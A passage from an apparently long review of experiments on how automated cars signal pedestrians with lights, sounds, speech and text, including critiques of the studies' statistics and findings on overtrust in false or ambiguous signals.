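The signal people prefer may also depend on the message. Florentine and co-workers found that people preferred lights for showing that a vehicle would yield, while Merat and co-workers found that people preferred sounds for showing that it had detected them. Dey and colleagues describe these findings as contradictory, but they concern different messages, and people may want a light for one and a sound for the other. That would support using complementary signals, though neither finding comes from testing them together.

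### From preferred to better

All of these experiments favour combining signals in some form, but they offer less independent support than their number suggests. Ahn and Lim worked on both Korean experiments, and Mahadevan and colleagues did not test any single-signal designs for comparison. The experiments with the clearest preferences had between ten and 36 participants. Ahn and Lim's participants were all young students, mostly of engineering or design, who may judge a device by how complete it seems.

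Comparing designs side by side also favours the one with more features. Someone who has just experienced a display with a beep will notice the beep is missing when the same display appears in silence, whereas a pedestrian on a street meets only the signal that the approaching car has. A choice between two designs also doesn't measure how much better people think one is, so if everyone thinks a beep makes a display very slightly better, they will all choose the display with the beep.

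People can also prefer signals that they understand less well. In de Clercq's experiment, WALK was the clearest of the four signals but had the worst average preference rank. A combination could likewise be popular because it seems friendly or thorough, even if it doesn't help anyone decide sooner. People might also dislike a second signal that would keep them safe if they missed the first.

These preferences are harder to interpret because participants were new to the signals and used them for less than an hour. One of Mahadevan's participants expected to need strong signals at first and fewer once AVs became familiar. If so, a second signal could be useful during the first few encounters but tiresome after many, particularly if it is a sound that also reaches people who aren't crossing.

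A better test would start with single signals that people understand equally well, switch them on at the same moment, and measure responses while the car approaches. It would also need to include the pedestrians who most need a backup signal, such as those who are looking away or cannot see or hear one of the signals. Dey and colleagues found no measurable difference in willingness to cross between single and combined signals, but their participants were attentive and had already learned the signals.

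## Experiments that separate the effect of light from that of sound

To find out what a sound adds to a light, researchers have to test the light alone, the sound alone, both together and neither. An experiment that tests every combination in this way has a factorial design. Several of the experiments in which people preferred combined signals left out some of the combinations, and Xu and colleagues kept the car's light and text on throughout their noise experiment.

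### Main effects and interactions

Suppose willingness to cross, on a slider from 0 to 100, averages 30 with no signal, 60 with a light and 50 with a sound. The light alone adds 30 points and the sound alone adds 20. If the two work independently, the average with both should be 80. An average of 60 would mean the sound adds nothing for people who already have the light, while an average of 90 would mean the signals reinforce each other. The difference between the observed average and 80 is the interaction between light and sound.

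Researchers usually also report a main effect for each signal, which is its effect averaged over the other conditions. If sound adds 20 points without the light and nothing with it, its main effect is 10 points. A significant main effect of sound therefore doesn't show that a car with a light should also have a sound, because that depends on the interaction between the two.

A factorial design also makes good use of a small group of participants. Switching a light, a bell and a hum on or off independently gives eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), four with the bell and four without it. Comparing those two halves uses every response from every participant, whereas comparing the light alone with the light and bell together uses only a quarter of the responses.

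### A light band, a bell and a hum

Dey and colleagues tested those eight combinations with 29 university students and staff, 21 of them women, whose average age was about 30. The researchers filmed a Toyota Prius whose driver hid under a cover shaped like a car seat, then added the pulsing band and the sounds to the footage. Each combination had its own block of six videos, which showed three vehicle behaviours twice each. The blocks came in random order.

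The table shows how much the choice of signal affected willingness to cross.

| What the car did | F | Partial eta squared | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked from 50 km/h and stopped 5 metres away | 25.70 | 0.479 | All seven signal conditions differed from no signal, but not from one another |
| Slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and drove on | 4.18 | 0.130 | Only the combination of all three signals differed from no signal |
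| Drove past at 50 km/h | 1.35 | 0.046 | None |

The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance, so it is close to 1 when the conditions make no difference. Partial eta squared measures the size of an effect on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of 0.479 means that the signal condition accounted for about 48% of the variation in willingness that remained after the analysis removed other sources, such as some people being more cautious than others. Most of this large effect comes from the difference between having a signal and having none, since the seven signal conditions did not differ significantly from one another.

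Dey and colleagues also compared the conditions every half second as the car came to a stop. With the light, the bell, the light and bell together, or all three signals together, willingness first became significantly higher than without a signal at 5.5 seconds before the stop. With the light and hum or the bell and hum, this happened at 5 seconds, and with the hum alone at 4.5 seconds. The effect was largest about 3 seconds before the stop.

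The hum may have come last because it started later than the other signals. The light began to pulse before the car braked, but the hum can't fall until the car slows. Dey and colleagues suggest that the signals performed alike because they all conveyed the same information at the same time, and they cite Pelikan and Jung's argument that timing matters more than which sense a signal uses. By their own description, however, the hum conveyed this information about a second later than the light. The order in which the conditions diverged from the car without signals fits the argument about timing, but this is only weak evidence, because the hum did not differ significantly from the other signals at any moment.

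### A car that slows but does not stop

The car that slowed to 20 km/h confused people most. Without a signal, their willingness to cross fell as the car approached, rose when it slowed, and dropped abruptly once they realised it was still coming. With signals, willingness stayed lower from about five seconds before the car reached them. A signal could therefore keep people from mistaking cautious driving for yielding, which is a more direct safety benefit than helping them start crossing earlier.

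When the car is not yielding, the light glows steadily, the hum holds its pitch and the bell is silent. The combination of all three signals therefore looked and sounded the same as the light with the hum, and the bell alone was indistinguishable from no signal. Although only the combination of all three differed significantly from no signal in this situation, the result does not show that three signals protect people better than two.

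These conditions differed only in what participants knew. Before each block, the experimenter had explained which signals a yielding car would give, so when participants heard no bell, they knew the car was not yielding. One participant took this as a clear rule: "if you don't hear anything, don't cross". A pedestrian who had never encountered such a car would learn nothing from the silence, and the rule would not help on a street where only some cars have bells.

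### Ratings and complaints

The questionnaire results followed the same pattern as the slider ratings. The car without signals scored worse than the signal conditions on most of the six user-experience scales, and the seven signal conditions did not differ significantly from one another. The hum alone was the weakest condition of the seven and did not score significantly better than the car without signals on attractiveness or on how easy the encounter was to understand.

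At the end, participants ranked only the three single signals, not the combinations. The average order was bell, light, hum, but the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence on how much people liked the combinations comes from the questionnaire and from interviews of about ten minutes. The table shows how many of the 29 participants volunteered an opinion.

| Signal | Said they liked it | Reported dislike or difficulty |
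|---|---|---|
| Light band | 6 | 7 |
| Bell | 12 | 5 |
| Hum | 9 | 13 |
| All three together | 3 | 14 |

The complaints about the light were mostly practical. People found it hard to tell from a distance whether the band was pulsing or steady. Some found the bell friendly, while others felt hurried across or told to get out of the way. Eight people wondered whether the falling hum meant anything, because the pitch of a sound also changes when its source moves past a listener.

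Eleven participants said that combined signals could complement each other and reassure them, typically by confirming what they had already seen or heard. But 15 said they had concentrated on one signal and ignored the rest, which could explain why the extra signals made no measurable difference to their willingness to cross.

Dey and colleagues conclude that most people found the three signals together unpleasant. Only 14 of 29 people said so, though others may have felt the same. The dislike seems to have been specific to that combination. Several people said the second sound didn't help, and the researchers had the impression that most would have liked one light with one sound.

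### What "no difference" can show

When an experiment finds no significant difference between two signals, they may work equally well, or the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false alarms on average even if no signal had any effect. Dey and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 0.05 to about 0.0018.

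The correction reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 29 people and this threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations. If the difference between each person's responses to two signals had a standard deviation of 15 slider points, the average difference would have to be about 12 points. The experiment would usually miss a 5-point increase in willingness from adding a second signal.

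The researchers also seem to have applied the correction twice. Of the 21 comparisons between one signal condition and another, 16 have a p-value of exactly 1.000, which is typical when software has already multiplied each p-value by the number of comparisons and capped the result at 1. Holding these values to the stricter threshold as well makes the test far too demanding. The double correction doesn't change the main finding, since the smallest of the 21 values, 0.117, is above even the ordinary threshold. But it could have hidden differences in the half-second comparisons and in the videos where the car slowed without stopping.

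The five remaining p-values all come from comparing a condition that included the hum with one that didn't, and all would be below 0.05 without the correction. The hum may therefore have affected willingness to cross, although the p-values don't show in which direction. Nobody predicted this pattern, so it justifies only a further test.

Dey and colleagues analysed the eight combinations of light, bell and hum as eight separate signals. They did not report main effects or interactions, so they did not use the main advantage of their factorial design. A factorial analysis could have tested the effect of the hum directly by comparing the four conditions with it against the four without it.

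Even so, their results suggest that the signals' effects largely overlap. One signal increased willingness substantially. If a second had increased it by as much again, even this demanding test would probably have detected the difference, unless people were already near the top of the slider. It remains uncertain whether a second signal adds a little or nothing.

A second signal could add little in this setting. It helps people who miss or misunderstand the first signal, and hardly any participants would have done either, because they stood in a silent room, watched a single car on an empty road, and already knew and trusted the signals.

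Dey and colleagues conclude that designers can choose signals for comfort and accessibility without losing effectiveness. That is reasonable for attentive people who have learned the signals. But they recruited only people with normal or corrected vision, so the experiment can't show how well the bell or the hum would work for someone who cannot see the car. Their finding that extra signals did no measurable harm has the same limits as their finding of no measurable benefit.

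### Four displays, with and without speech

Xu and colleagues tested 32 people, half of whom were deaf or hard of hearing and so had more reason to need a choice of signals. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants had an average age of 46, and the hearing participants 26. In virtual reality, they walked across a two-lane road where one AV and nine human-driven cars drove in the near lane. Only the AV stopped, though the researchers had told participants that either kind of car might stop.

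The AV had one of four visual conditions:

- no active signal;
- a light strip that pulsed more and more slowly as the car braked, then stayed on;
- the light strip with the word "SLOWING", then "STOPPED";
- the light strip with a standing figure, then a walking one.

Each appeared with and without speech, making eight conditions. The voice said "I'm deaccelerating" 1.5 seconds after the car began to slow and "I'm stopped" when it came to rest. All the cars, including the human-driven ones, made the warning sound of an electric vehicle. Each participant crossed twice in every condition, for 512 crossings in total.

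The experiment tested each visual condition with and without speech, but it never showed the text or the figures without the light strip. It can therefore show what text adds to a light, but not whether text alone would have done as well. The table gives the averages for all 32 participants.

| Measure | No visual signal | Light | Light and text | Light and figure | Without speech | With speech |
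|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 3.74 | 4.08 |
| Usefulness (-2 to +2) | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction (-2 to +2) | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 0.27 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| Time until stepping into the road | 7.10 s | 6.36 s | 6.03 s | 6.09 s | No significant difference | No significant difference |

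The light alone improved all four ratings, and adding text or a figure improved them further. Speech also improved all four, with a small but significant effect on satisfaction. The paper's abstract mentions trust, usefulness and perceived safety but not satisfaction.

People's behaviour changed less than their ratings. With any visual signal, they stepped into the road 0.7 to 1.1 seconds sooner than with none. Text and figures did not make them step out significantly sooner than the light alone did, even though people felt much safer with them. Speech had no significant effect on when they stepped out.

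### When speech adds to a display

The main effect of speech is an average over cars with and without a visual signal. For usefulness and satisfaction, Xu and colleagues also found a significant interaction, and the effect of speech differed greatly between these two kinds of car. The figure marked "about" in the table comes from the averages they report.

| Visual condition | Usefulness without speech | Usefulness with speech | Satisfaction without speech | Satisfaction with speech |
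|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visual signal | 0.07 | 0.84 | -0.14 | 0.52 |
| Light | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.80 | about 0.92 |
| Light and text | 1.44 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Light and figure | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

Speech alone raised usefulness by 0.77 points, and the light alone raised it by 0.89. A car with both scored 1.16, below the 1.73 expected if the two effects had added up. As in Dey's experiment, each signal added less when the other was present.

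The pattern is starker for satisfaction. Speech added 0.66 points to a car with no visual signal, about 0.1 to one with a light, and practically nothing to one with text or a figure. Nearly all of the small overall gain in satisfaction therefore came from cars with no visual signal. A carmaker that had already chosen a light with text could not expect speech to make the encounter more pleasant. This may be partly because the scale stops at +2, which leaves less room for ratings already well above 1 to rise.

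Xu and colleagues report no such interaction for trust or perceived safety. The best estimate is therefore that speech made people feel safer by about half a point whether or not the car had a visual signal. Interactions are harder to detect than main effects, so Xu and colleagues could have missed a moderate one with a group of 32. Still, their result is stronger evidence than the earlier preference studies that adding sound to a visual signal can increase perceived safety.

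Xu's results probably differ from Dey's more because of what participants knew than because of which senses the signals used. Dey's participants had learned what each signal meant, whereas some of Xu's said they had to guess the meaning of the light, and eight said it was unclear. Text and speech both put the message into words, which should help people who are unsure of the light. In Xu's experiment, the largest gain from combining signals came from adding text or a figure to the light, a combination that uses only sight.

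The eye-tracking data suggest that the light and the text were useful at different distances. According to the researchers, people noticed the light while the car was far away and turned to the display as it came closer. Without speech, they looked at the light strip for an average of 0.86 seconds when it was the only signal, but for only about 0.2 seconds when there was also text or a figure. People also spent about a second less looking at the car when it had text or a figure, but they stepped out about a second sooner, so they may just have had less time to look.

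### Why speech did not change when people crossed

The voice started 1.5 seconds after the visual signals, and the first message took another 1.3 seconds. That delay put speech at a disadvantage, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people had time to act on what they heard. They had heard the full message 2.8 seconds after the car began to slow, and on average they didn't step out until at least three seconds later.

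All 16 hearing participants could hear the voice, but only nine of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could. Of the four who used British Sign Language, two heard nothing and two heard a sound but couldn't make out words. The average effect of speech therefore includes several people on whom speech could have had little effect.

One of the two people who heard nothing could hear the message when the researchers played it again after the experiment. The researchers suspect inattentional deafness, in which people fail to notice a sound while concentrating on a demanding visual task. This would count against the simple version of multiple resource theory, in which a visual task doesn't interfere with hearing, but one person's experience is weak evidence.

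The two who heard a sound without words did better when the car also displayed text. They matched the noise to the word "STOPPED", and one said that this "helped me go". Here the combination did something that speech alone could not, because the text explained the sound. Xu and colleagues recommend using the same words in text and speech, but as their own car slowed, it displayed "SLOWING" and said "deaccelerating", a word that several participants wanted to replace with a simpler one.

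The experiment also tested the signals under easy conditions. The AV had no driver, carried a cyan lamp on its windscreen and always stopped, so after a few crossings participants could have learned to rely on the lamp, regardless of the car's other signals. Nobody stepped out in front of a human-driven car, and there were no crashes. But because no signal was ever wrong, the faster crossings can't show whether people were checking the car's motion as carefully as before.

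### Hearing and deaf participants compared

Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did not differ significantly from hearing participants in their overall ratings, but they looked at the car for longer (4.95 seconds compared with 3.32). The researchers attribute this to caution. The hearing participants were also about 20 years younger on average, so age could account for some of the difference.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the light alone raised average perceived safety by 1.03 points in both groups, from 0.60 to 1.63 among hearing participants and from -0.07 to 0.96 among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. The gain was statistically significant only in the hearing group because ratings in the other group were more spread out. They state that the light alone made only the hearing participants feel safer, but the averages don't support such a sharp contrast.

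As expected, hearing participants rated sound signals as more necessary than deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did, but the difference was not significant (5.06 versus 4.31 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7). Both groups considered visual signals more necessary than sound. When all 32 participants chose between the car with speech and the car without it, 19 preferred speech and 13 preferred silence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidently, many people rated the car with speech higher even though they did not want cars to speak.

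The ranking of the visual signals was clearer. Nineteen people ranked the light with the figure first and 12 the light with text, while 28 ranked the car without a visual signal last. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend text as the starting point. Fourteen people found the figures unclear, especially the standing one, and seven treated them like traffic signs and took the walking figure as advice to cross, although the researchers had meant it to show only that the car had stopped.

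### A light band and augmented-reality glasses

A signal described as "multimodal" may not include sound. Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, use the word for two visual signals shown together. One was a cyan light band around the whole car, which pulsed when the car yielded. The other appeared in augmented-reality glasses, which the researchers simulated in a virtual-reality headset. The glasses showed the car's planned path on the road and, once the car began to brake, a white line where it would stop.

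The 40 participants, aged 20 to 43, stood at the edge of a shared space while automated cars approached from the left and the right at 20 km/h. Each scene used the light band, the glasses, both or neither, and either both cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. The table covers the scenes where both cars yielded, and its times run from the start of the scene until participants pressed a button and stepped forward.

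| Signal | Time until crossing began | Perceived safety (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.92 s | 4.40 |
| Light band | 12.69 s | 5.25 |
| Glasses | 11.46 s | 6.05 |
| Light band and glasses | 11.48 s | 6.48 |

The speeds and distances in the paper imply that the cars stopped about 12.8 seconds into the scene. Without a signal, people typically set off about a second after the cars had stopped. With the light band, they set off at about the time the cars stopped, and with the glasses, more than a second before.

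Adding the light band to the glasses saved no time, but it made people feel safer by 0.43 points, about half of what the light band added on its own. A second signal can therefore reassure people who have already decided to cross, a benefit that crossing times alone would not have shown.

The combination also didn't seem to overload people. On a scale from 0 to 20, mental workload averaged 9.53 without a signal, 7.23 with the light band, 4.63 with the glasses and 4.38 with both. The light band reduced workload only when both cars yielded. When the cars behaved differently from each other, people needed to know what each one would do, and the path and stopping line showed this directly. The paper also reports that the signals made the cars easier to understand, but several of the average ratings are above 5 on what it describes as a five-point scale.

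The advantage of the glasses came from giving people more information than the light did, not from augmented reality itself. A pulsing light band shows that a car is yielding, but not where it will stop or for whom. The glasses also displayed information only about the cars that mattered to the wearer. Few pedestrians own such glasses, so Wilbrink and Oehl argue for keeping the light band to give everyone else a signal. That is a good reason to combine the two, whether or not two signals work better than one for the same person.

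### People with intellectual disabilities

The participants in all of these experiments could attend to two signals at once. People with intellectual disabilities often have less working memory, so a second signal might be harder for them to process. Haimerl and colleagues tested this online with 64 people who had intellectual disabilities and 56 who did not. Staff at sheltered workshops helped participants with the questionnaire when they needed it, and the researchers used a simplified version of the user-experience scales.

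Participants watched an empty car yield with a green light on its front, a pulsing electronic sound, both or neither. In the abstract, Haimerl and colleagues report that the combination did worse for people with intellectual disabilities, both in their crossing decisions and in pragmatic quality (how clear, easy and efficient it seemed). In the introduction, however, they report no significant differences between the ratings of participants with and without intellectual disabilities. The result justifies including people with intellectual disabilities in future tests, but it doesn't establish that combined signals are bad for them.

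The choice of sound may also have worsened the results for the combination. The researchers wanted a sound that would be audible in traffic and would express danger or prompt caution, but they used it for a car that was giving way, so it nearly contradicted the green light. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, also began to brake only about 20 metres away, which requires braking about twice as hard as in Dey's videos. A spoken phrase, a gentle bell or a car that slowed earlier might have given a different result.

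### When the listener is not watching the car

A sound should add most when people are not already looking at the vehicle. *Evaluating the Need for Additional Noise in Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (Sun, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closer to that situation, though with cyclists instead of pedestrians. In virtual reality, 40 people cycled along a straight road past parked vehicles with a visual signal on the roof. Some of the electric vehicles also gave a warning sound. Sun varied the background noise (54 or 68 decibels) and the distance at which the signals started (15, 20 or 25 metres).

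With the added sound, cyclists noticed the vehicles earlier, braked more smoothly and reported feeling safer. Cyclists have to watch the road ahead, so they can easily miss a light on one of many parked vehicles. The pedestrians in the other experiments were waiting for an approaching car and so had reason to look at it. This difference could explain why sound changed the cyclists' behavior but had no measurable effect on when Xu's participants stepped out.

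Sun never presented the sound without the visual signal, so the thesis can't show whether the light contributed anything once the sound was there. Sun also instructed participants to slow down or steer away as soon as they noticed a warning. Their earlier reactions with the sound therefore show that it made the vehicles easier to notice, but not what cyclists would do without that instruction.

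## Experiments with wrong, ambiguous or distracting signals

In most of the experiments described so far, a yielding signal meant that the car was going to yield. Those experiments can't show what happens when the signal is wrong, when the car is slowing for something else, or when a car in the next lane keeps going.

Suppose a car's light correctly signals 999 stops, then comes on by mistake when the car isn't stopping. A pedestrian who steps out whenever the light pulses feels safer on all 1,000 approaches but is in serious danger on the last one. A pedestrian who also checks that the car is slowing loses about a second each time but avoids that danger. If researchers asked both pedestrians about the first 999 crossings, they would hear only about the light's benefits.

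### Overtrust and calibrated trust

Trust in an automated system is a person's expectation that it will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* distinguishes three levels. Appropriate trust, often called calibrated trust, matches the system's capabilities, while overtrust exceeds them. Distrust falls short of them, so people ignore a signal that could have helped them.

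Overtrust is an attitude that leads to a behaviour called overreliance, which for a pedestrian means paying too little attention to how the car is moving. Questionnaires measure the attitude, but researchers have to watch people cross to measure the behaviour. A signal that is nearly always right deserves a lot of trust, so a high trust score is not a problem in itself. A rise in trust is an improvement only if the signal is reliable enough to justify it.

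### False yielding signals

The most direct way to test a wrong signal is to switch on a yielding signal while the car keeps going. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each complete 50 trials in a walk-in pedestrian simulator. The approaching car either began to yield 33 or 43 metres away or did not yield. The signal came on only if the car was yielding, except in two trials where it came on although the car was not going to stop.

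Lee and colleagues report that about 30% of participants collided with a virtual car when its signal contradicted its motion, after a series of earlier encounters had led them to rely on the signal. Because a virtual car can't hurt anyone, this figure is not an estimate of what would happen on a street. But it shows that many people will follow a signal they have learned even when the car's motion contradicts it. Later researchers cite *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer et al., 2019) as early evidence that pedestrians can trust these signals too much.

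*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) measured how a false signal affects people's feelings. In the experiment, 149 people watched online videos of an automated car and bus approaching through a shared space at 30 km/h. The vehicle had no light, a steady light band or a band that began to pulse 25 metres away. Participants had learned that pulsing meant the vehicle would yield, but in some videos the band pulsed and the vehicle kept its speed.

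The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7 for vehicles that did not yield, with the ratings for yielding vehicles in the last two rows.

| Vehicle and measure | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives on: perceived safety | 2.37 | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Bus drives on: perceived safety | 2.37 | 2.97 | 3.73 |
| Car drives on: willingness to cross | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus drives on: willingness to cross | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
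| Car yields: willingness to cross | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Bus yields: willingness to cross | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |

The false signal made people feel more than a point safer in front of a vehicle that was not stopping. Lau and colleagues emphasise this result, but the effect on willingness to cross is just as worrying. The pulsing band raised willingness about as much when the vehicle didn't yield as when it did. Compared with no light, the increase was about 1.8 points when the car yielded and 1.7 when it didn't, and 1.9 points in both cases for the bus.

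People still watched the vehicle, since they were less willing to cross in front of a car with a false signal (3.55) than in front of a yielding car with no light (3.96). But the more willing they were to cross in front of a falsely signalling vehicle, the more they tended to say that the light had helped them decide, with correlations of 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus. Willingness to cross correlated much more weakly with how much they said the vehicle's motion had helped (0.24 for the car and 0.30 for the bus).

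Participants had little chance to notice the contradiction in the videos. Each video stopped 1.7 seconds after the light began to pulse, about the length of one pulse, with the vehicle 11 metres away. A car travelling at 30 km/h can still stop within that distance if it brakes fairly firmly, so a participant who believed the light could reasonably expect the braking to start at any moment. This may help explain why an earlier study by Dey and co-workers reached a different conclusion, finding that participants relied mainly on a real car's motion when it contradicted the signal.

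As in the team's other experiment with a car and a bus, the safety ratings may partly reflect how much people approved of the vehicle. The results show how a false signal changes people's feelings in the first two seconds, but not how many people would step into the road.

### A car that slows for something else

A signal that works correctly can still mislead people. For example, a car may slow for a red light just beyond a pedestrian, who then has to work out whether the car will stop before reaching them.

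In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, a 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an approaching car could be braking either for the pedestrian or to join a queue at a traffic light. The 30 participants wore a headset and stood beside a single-lane road 4.2 metres wide. Two cars approached from the right, and participants could cross between them if they felt comfortable. To the left, other cars were waiting at the traffic light. As soon as the first car had passed, the second, 40 metres away, began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian. In the other six it slowed more gently, drove past and joined the queue.

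The two kinds of braking look similar at first, as the table shows. The distances and speeds follow from the braking rates, which were 2.43 m/s² for the pedestrian and 1.52 m/s² for the queue.

| Time after braking starts | Stopping for the pedestrian | Slowing for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m away, 48 km/h | 40 m away, 48 km/h |
| 1 s | 28 m away, 39 km/h | 27 m away, 43 km/h |
| 2 s | 18 m away, 31 km/h | 16 m away, 37 km/h |
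| 3 s | 11 m away, 22 km/h | 7 m away, 32 km/h |
| 3.8 s | 7 m away, 15 km/h | Reaches the pedestrian at 27 km/h |

At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, crossing the lane takes three seconds. A pedestrian who sets off at once is across before the car arrives in either case, but one who waits two seconds, decides the car is yielding and then sets off will be in the middle of the lane when the car joining the queue arrives.

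The car had no signal, flashed its headlights three times or showed a slowly pulsing cyan light band. Both signals came on whenever the car braked for any reason, and nobody explained them to participants. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code doesn't accept this use. The light band was new to participants.

| | No signal | Light band | Flashed headlights |
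|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed at the ambiguous stage (car 6 to 39 m away), car stopping for them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed at the ambiguous stage, car slowing for the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart, since they crossed at this stage about twice as often when the car was stopping for them than when it was joining the queue. The flashed headlights made them more likely to cross in both situations. Eleven of the 14 collisions in the experiment happened with the flashed headlights, about 6% of the trials in which a car with this signal was joining the queue. The rate was about 1% with the band or no signal.

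The collisions came from only five people, so the exact rates are uncertain. The analysis also left out a thirtieth participant, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials where it was slowing for the queue. But the difference between the headlights and the other two conditions was statistically significant, and people's crossing decisions showed the same pattern.

The light band made no measurable difference to whether people crossed at the ambiguous stage, so it neither helped nor endangered them. This does not show that a light band is safer than flashed headlights, because people may respond to it more like the headlights once they have learned what it means. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining a new signal in advance also led people to trust it too much.

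This difference would not have shown up in ratings. In an earlier study by the same team, people rated the two signals almost equally for how well they conveyed "I am giving way" (4.18 out of 5 for the headlights and 3.93 for the band). They also felt about equally safe crossing in front of either.

Participants became more cautious with experience. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks of trials. When the car was joining the queue, people increasingly set off at once or stayed where they were. Once they had learned that the signals were unreliable, they also waited longer when a car with a signal was stopping for them, apparently to make sure that it was really slowing. They therefore lost some of the time that a signal could have saved them.

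### Signals in two lanes

Pedestrians on a wider road may see several signals at once, each accurate for its own car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested how this affects where people look and how they cross. Their 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, wore an eye-tracking headset and had to cross two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In each of the 18 trials, the cars in one lane yielded while those in the other did not.

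The cars in each lane showed either no signal, a message about the vehicle ("Braking" or "Driving"), or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). All the text was the same colour. The researchers tested every combination across the two lanes.

In the table, the far-lane share is the proportion of the time people spent looking at cars before crossing that they spent looking at the far lane. The safety margin is the time between a pedestrian leaving the path of the near-lane cars and the next car arriving there. Ye and colleagues class a margin under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

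| Near lane | Far lane | Wait before crossing | Far-lane share | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | No signal | 11.7 s | 17% | 2.6 s |
| Vehicle message | No signal | 8.9 s | 19% | 1.7 s |
| Instruction | No signal | 7.6 s | 18% | 1.8 s |
| No signal | Vehicle message | 9.5 s | 34% | 2.0 s |
| No signal | Instruction | 9.1 s | 27% | 2.0 s |
| Vehicle message | Vehicle message | 15.0 s | 27% | 1.6 s |
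| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 s | 27% | 1.9 s |
| Vehicle message | Instruction | 14.2 s | 33% | 1.2 s |
| Instruction | Vehicle message | 13.4 s | 34% | 1.4 s |

Signals in one lane shortened the wait by two to four seconds, as expected from single-car experiments. When both lanes had signals, people waited longer than with none. Mental workload followed the same pattern. In the statistical model, it was an estimated 17% to 36% lower with signals in one lane than with none, and 10% to 16% higher with signals in both.

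People left shorter safety margins in every condition with signals than in the condition without them. This was true even when both lanes had signals and people waited a long time, so waiting time is a poor guide to safety on a road like this. Margins were shortest with the two combinations that mixed instructions with vehicle messages, and both averages were below the researchers' threshold.

Signals in the far lane drew pedestrians' attention away from the near lane. Ye and colleagues call this distraction, but anyone crossing both lanes also needs to know what the far cars are doing. In their study, people who spent more of their time looking at far-lane cars before crossing had more serious conflicts in the near lane, but people who spent more of their signal-reading time on the far-lane signals had fewer serious conflicts in the far lane.

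### When a yielding car in one lane misleads people about the other

Ye and colleagues also estimated how often an accurate yielding signal in one lane misled people about the other lane. They counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them. The thresholds came from trials in which the yielding cars had no signal. The table shows how many of the 45 participants were misled by this definition.

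| Signal on the yielding cars | Other lane has no signal | Other lane shows "Driving" | Other lane shows "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking" in the near lane | 7 (16%) | 13 (29%) | 14 (31%) |
| "Walk" in the near lane | 19 (42%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) |
| "Braking" in the far lane | 5 (11%) | 3 (7%) | 5 (11%) |
| "Walk" in the far lane | 24 (53%) | 4 (9%) | 21 (47%) |

"Walk" was most misleading when the cars in the other lane had no signal. About half of the participants then seem to have applied the instruction to the whole road. The researchers conclude that a signal on the non-yielding cars helps prevent this mistake, but the table only partly supports this. When the near cars showed "Walk", either message in the far lane almost eliminated the mistake. When the near cars showed "Braking", adding a far-lane signal seemed to make the mistake more common, although the rise from 7 people to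 13 or 14 could be due to chance. With "Walk" in the far lane, "Driving" on the near cars helped a great deal, while "Stop" hardly helped. The researchers do not convincingly explain this difference.

The definition may also count some people as misled who looked and waited only briefly because they understood a clear sign quickly and decided correctly. But the measure seems to capture some danger. The odds of a serious conflict were about five times as high for people misled about the near lane by a far-lane signal, and more than twice as high for people misled about the far lane by a near-lane signal.

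Participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the vehicle messages, but the instructions were also the most likely to mislead them when only one lane had signals. Participants who expressed more trust in the signals tended to have more serious near-lane conflicts, while those who said they understood the signals better had fewer, which fits the distinction between overtrust and calibrated trust. Most participants were postgraduate students and all the cars moved slowly, so the size of these effects may differ on an ordinary street.

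### Several pedestrians and several vehicles

*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 54 papers that discuss signals in busier traffic. The most common concern, raised in 30 papers, was that pedestrians can't tell whom a signal is for. Fifteen papers discussed information overload, and 14 discussed the danger from traffic in other lanes. These counts don't measure how often each problem occurs, and only 16 of the papers tested signals with several vehicles or pedestrians.

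Two pedestrians 20 metres apart can both see the same light band, even if the car will drive past the nearer one before stopping for the other. In an experiment by Dey and co-workers, a signal that didn't single anyone out made participants more willing to cross even when the car was yielding to somebody else. Pedestrians can also make the opposite mistake. In another experiment, in a shared space, most participants noticed the light but did not assume it was for them, although nobody else was there.

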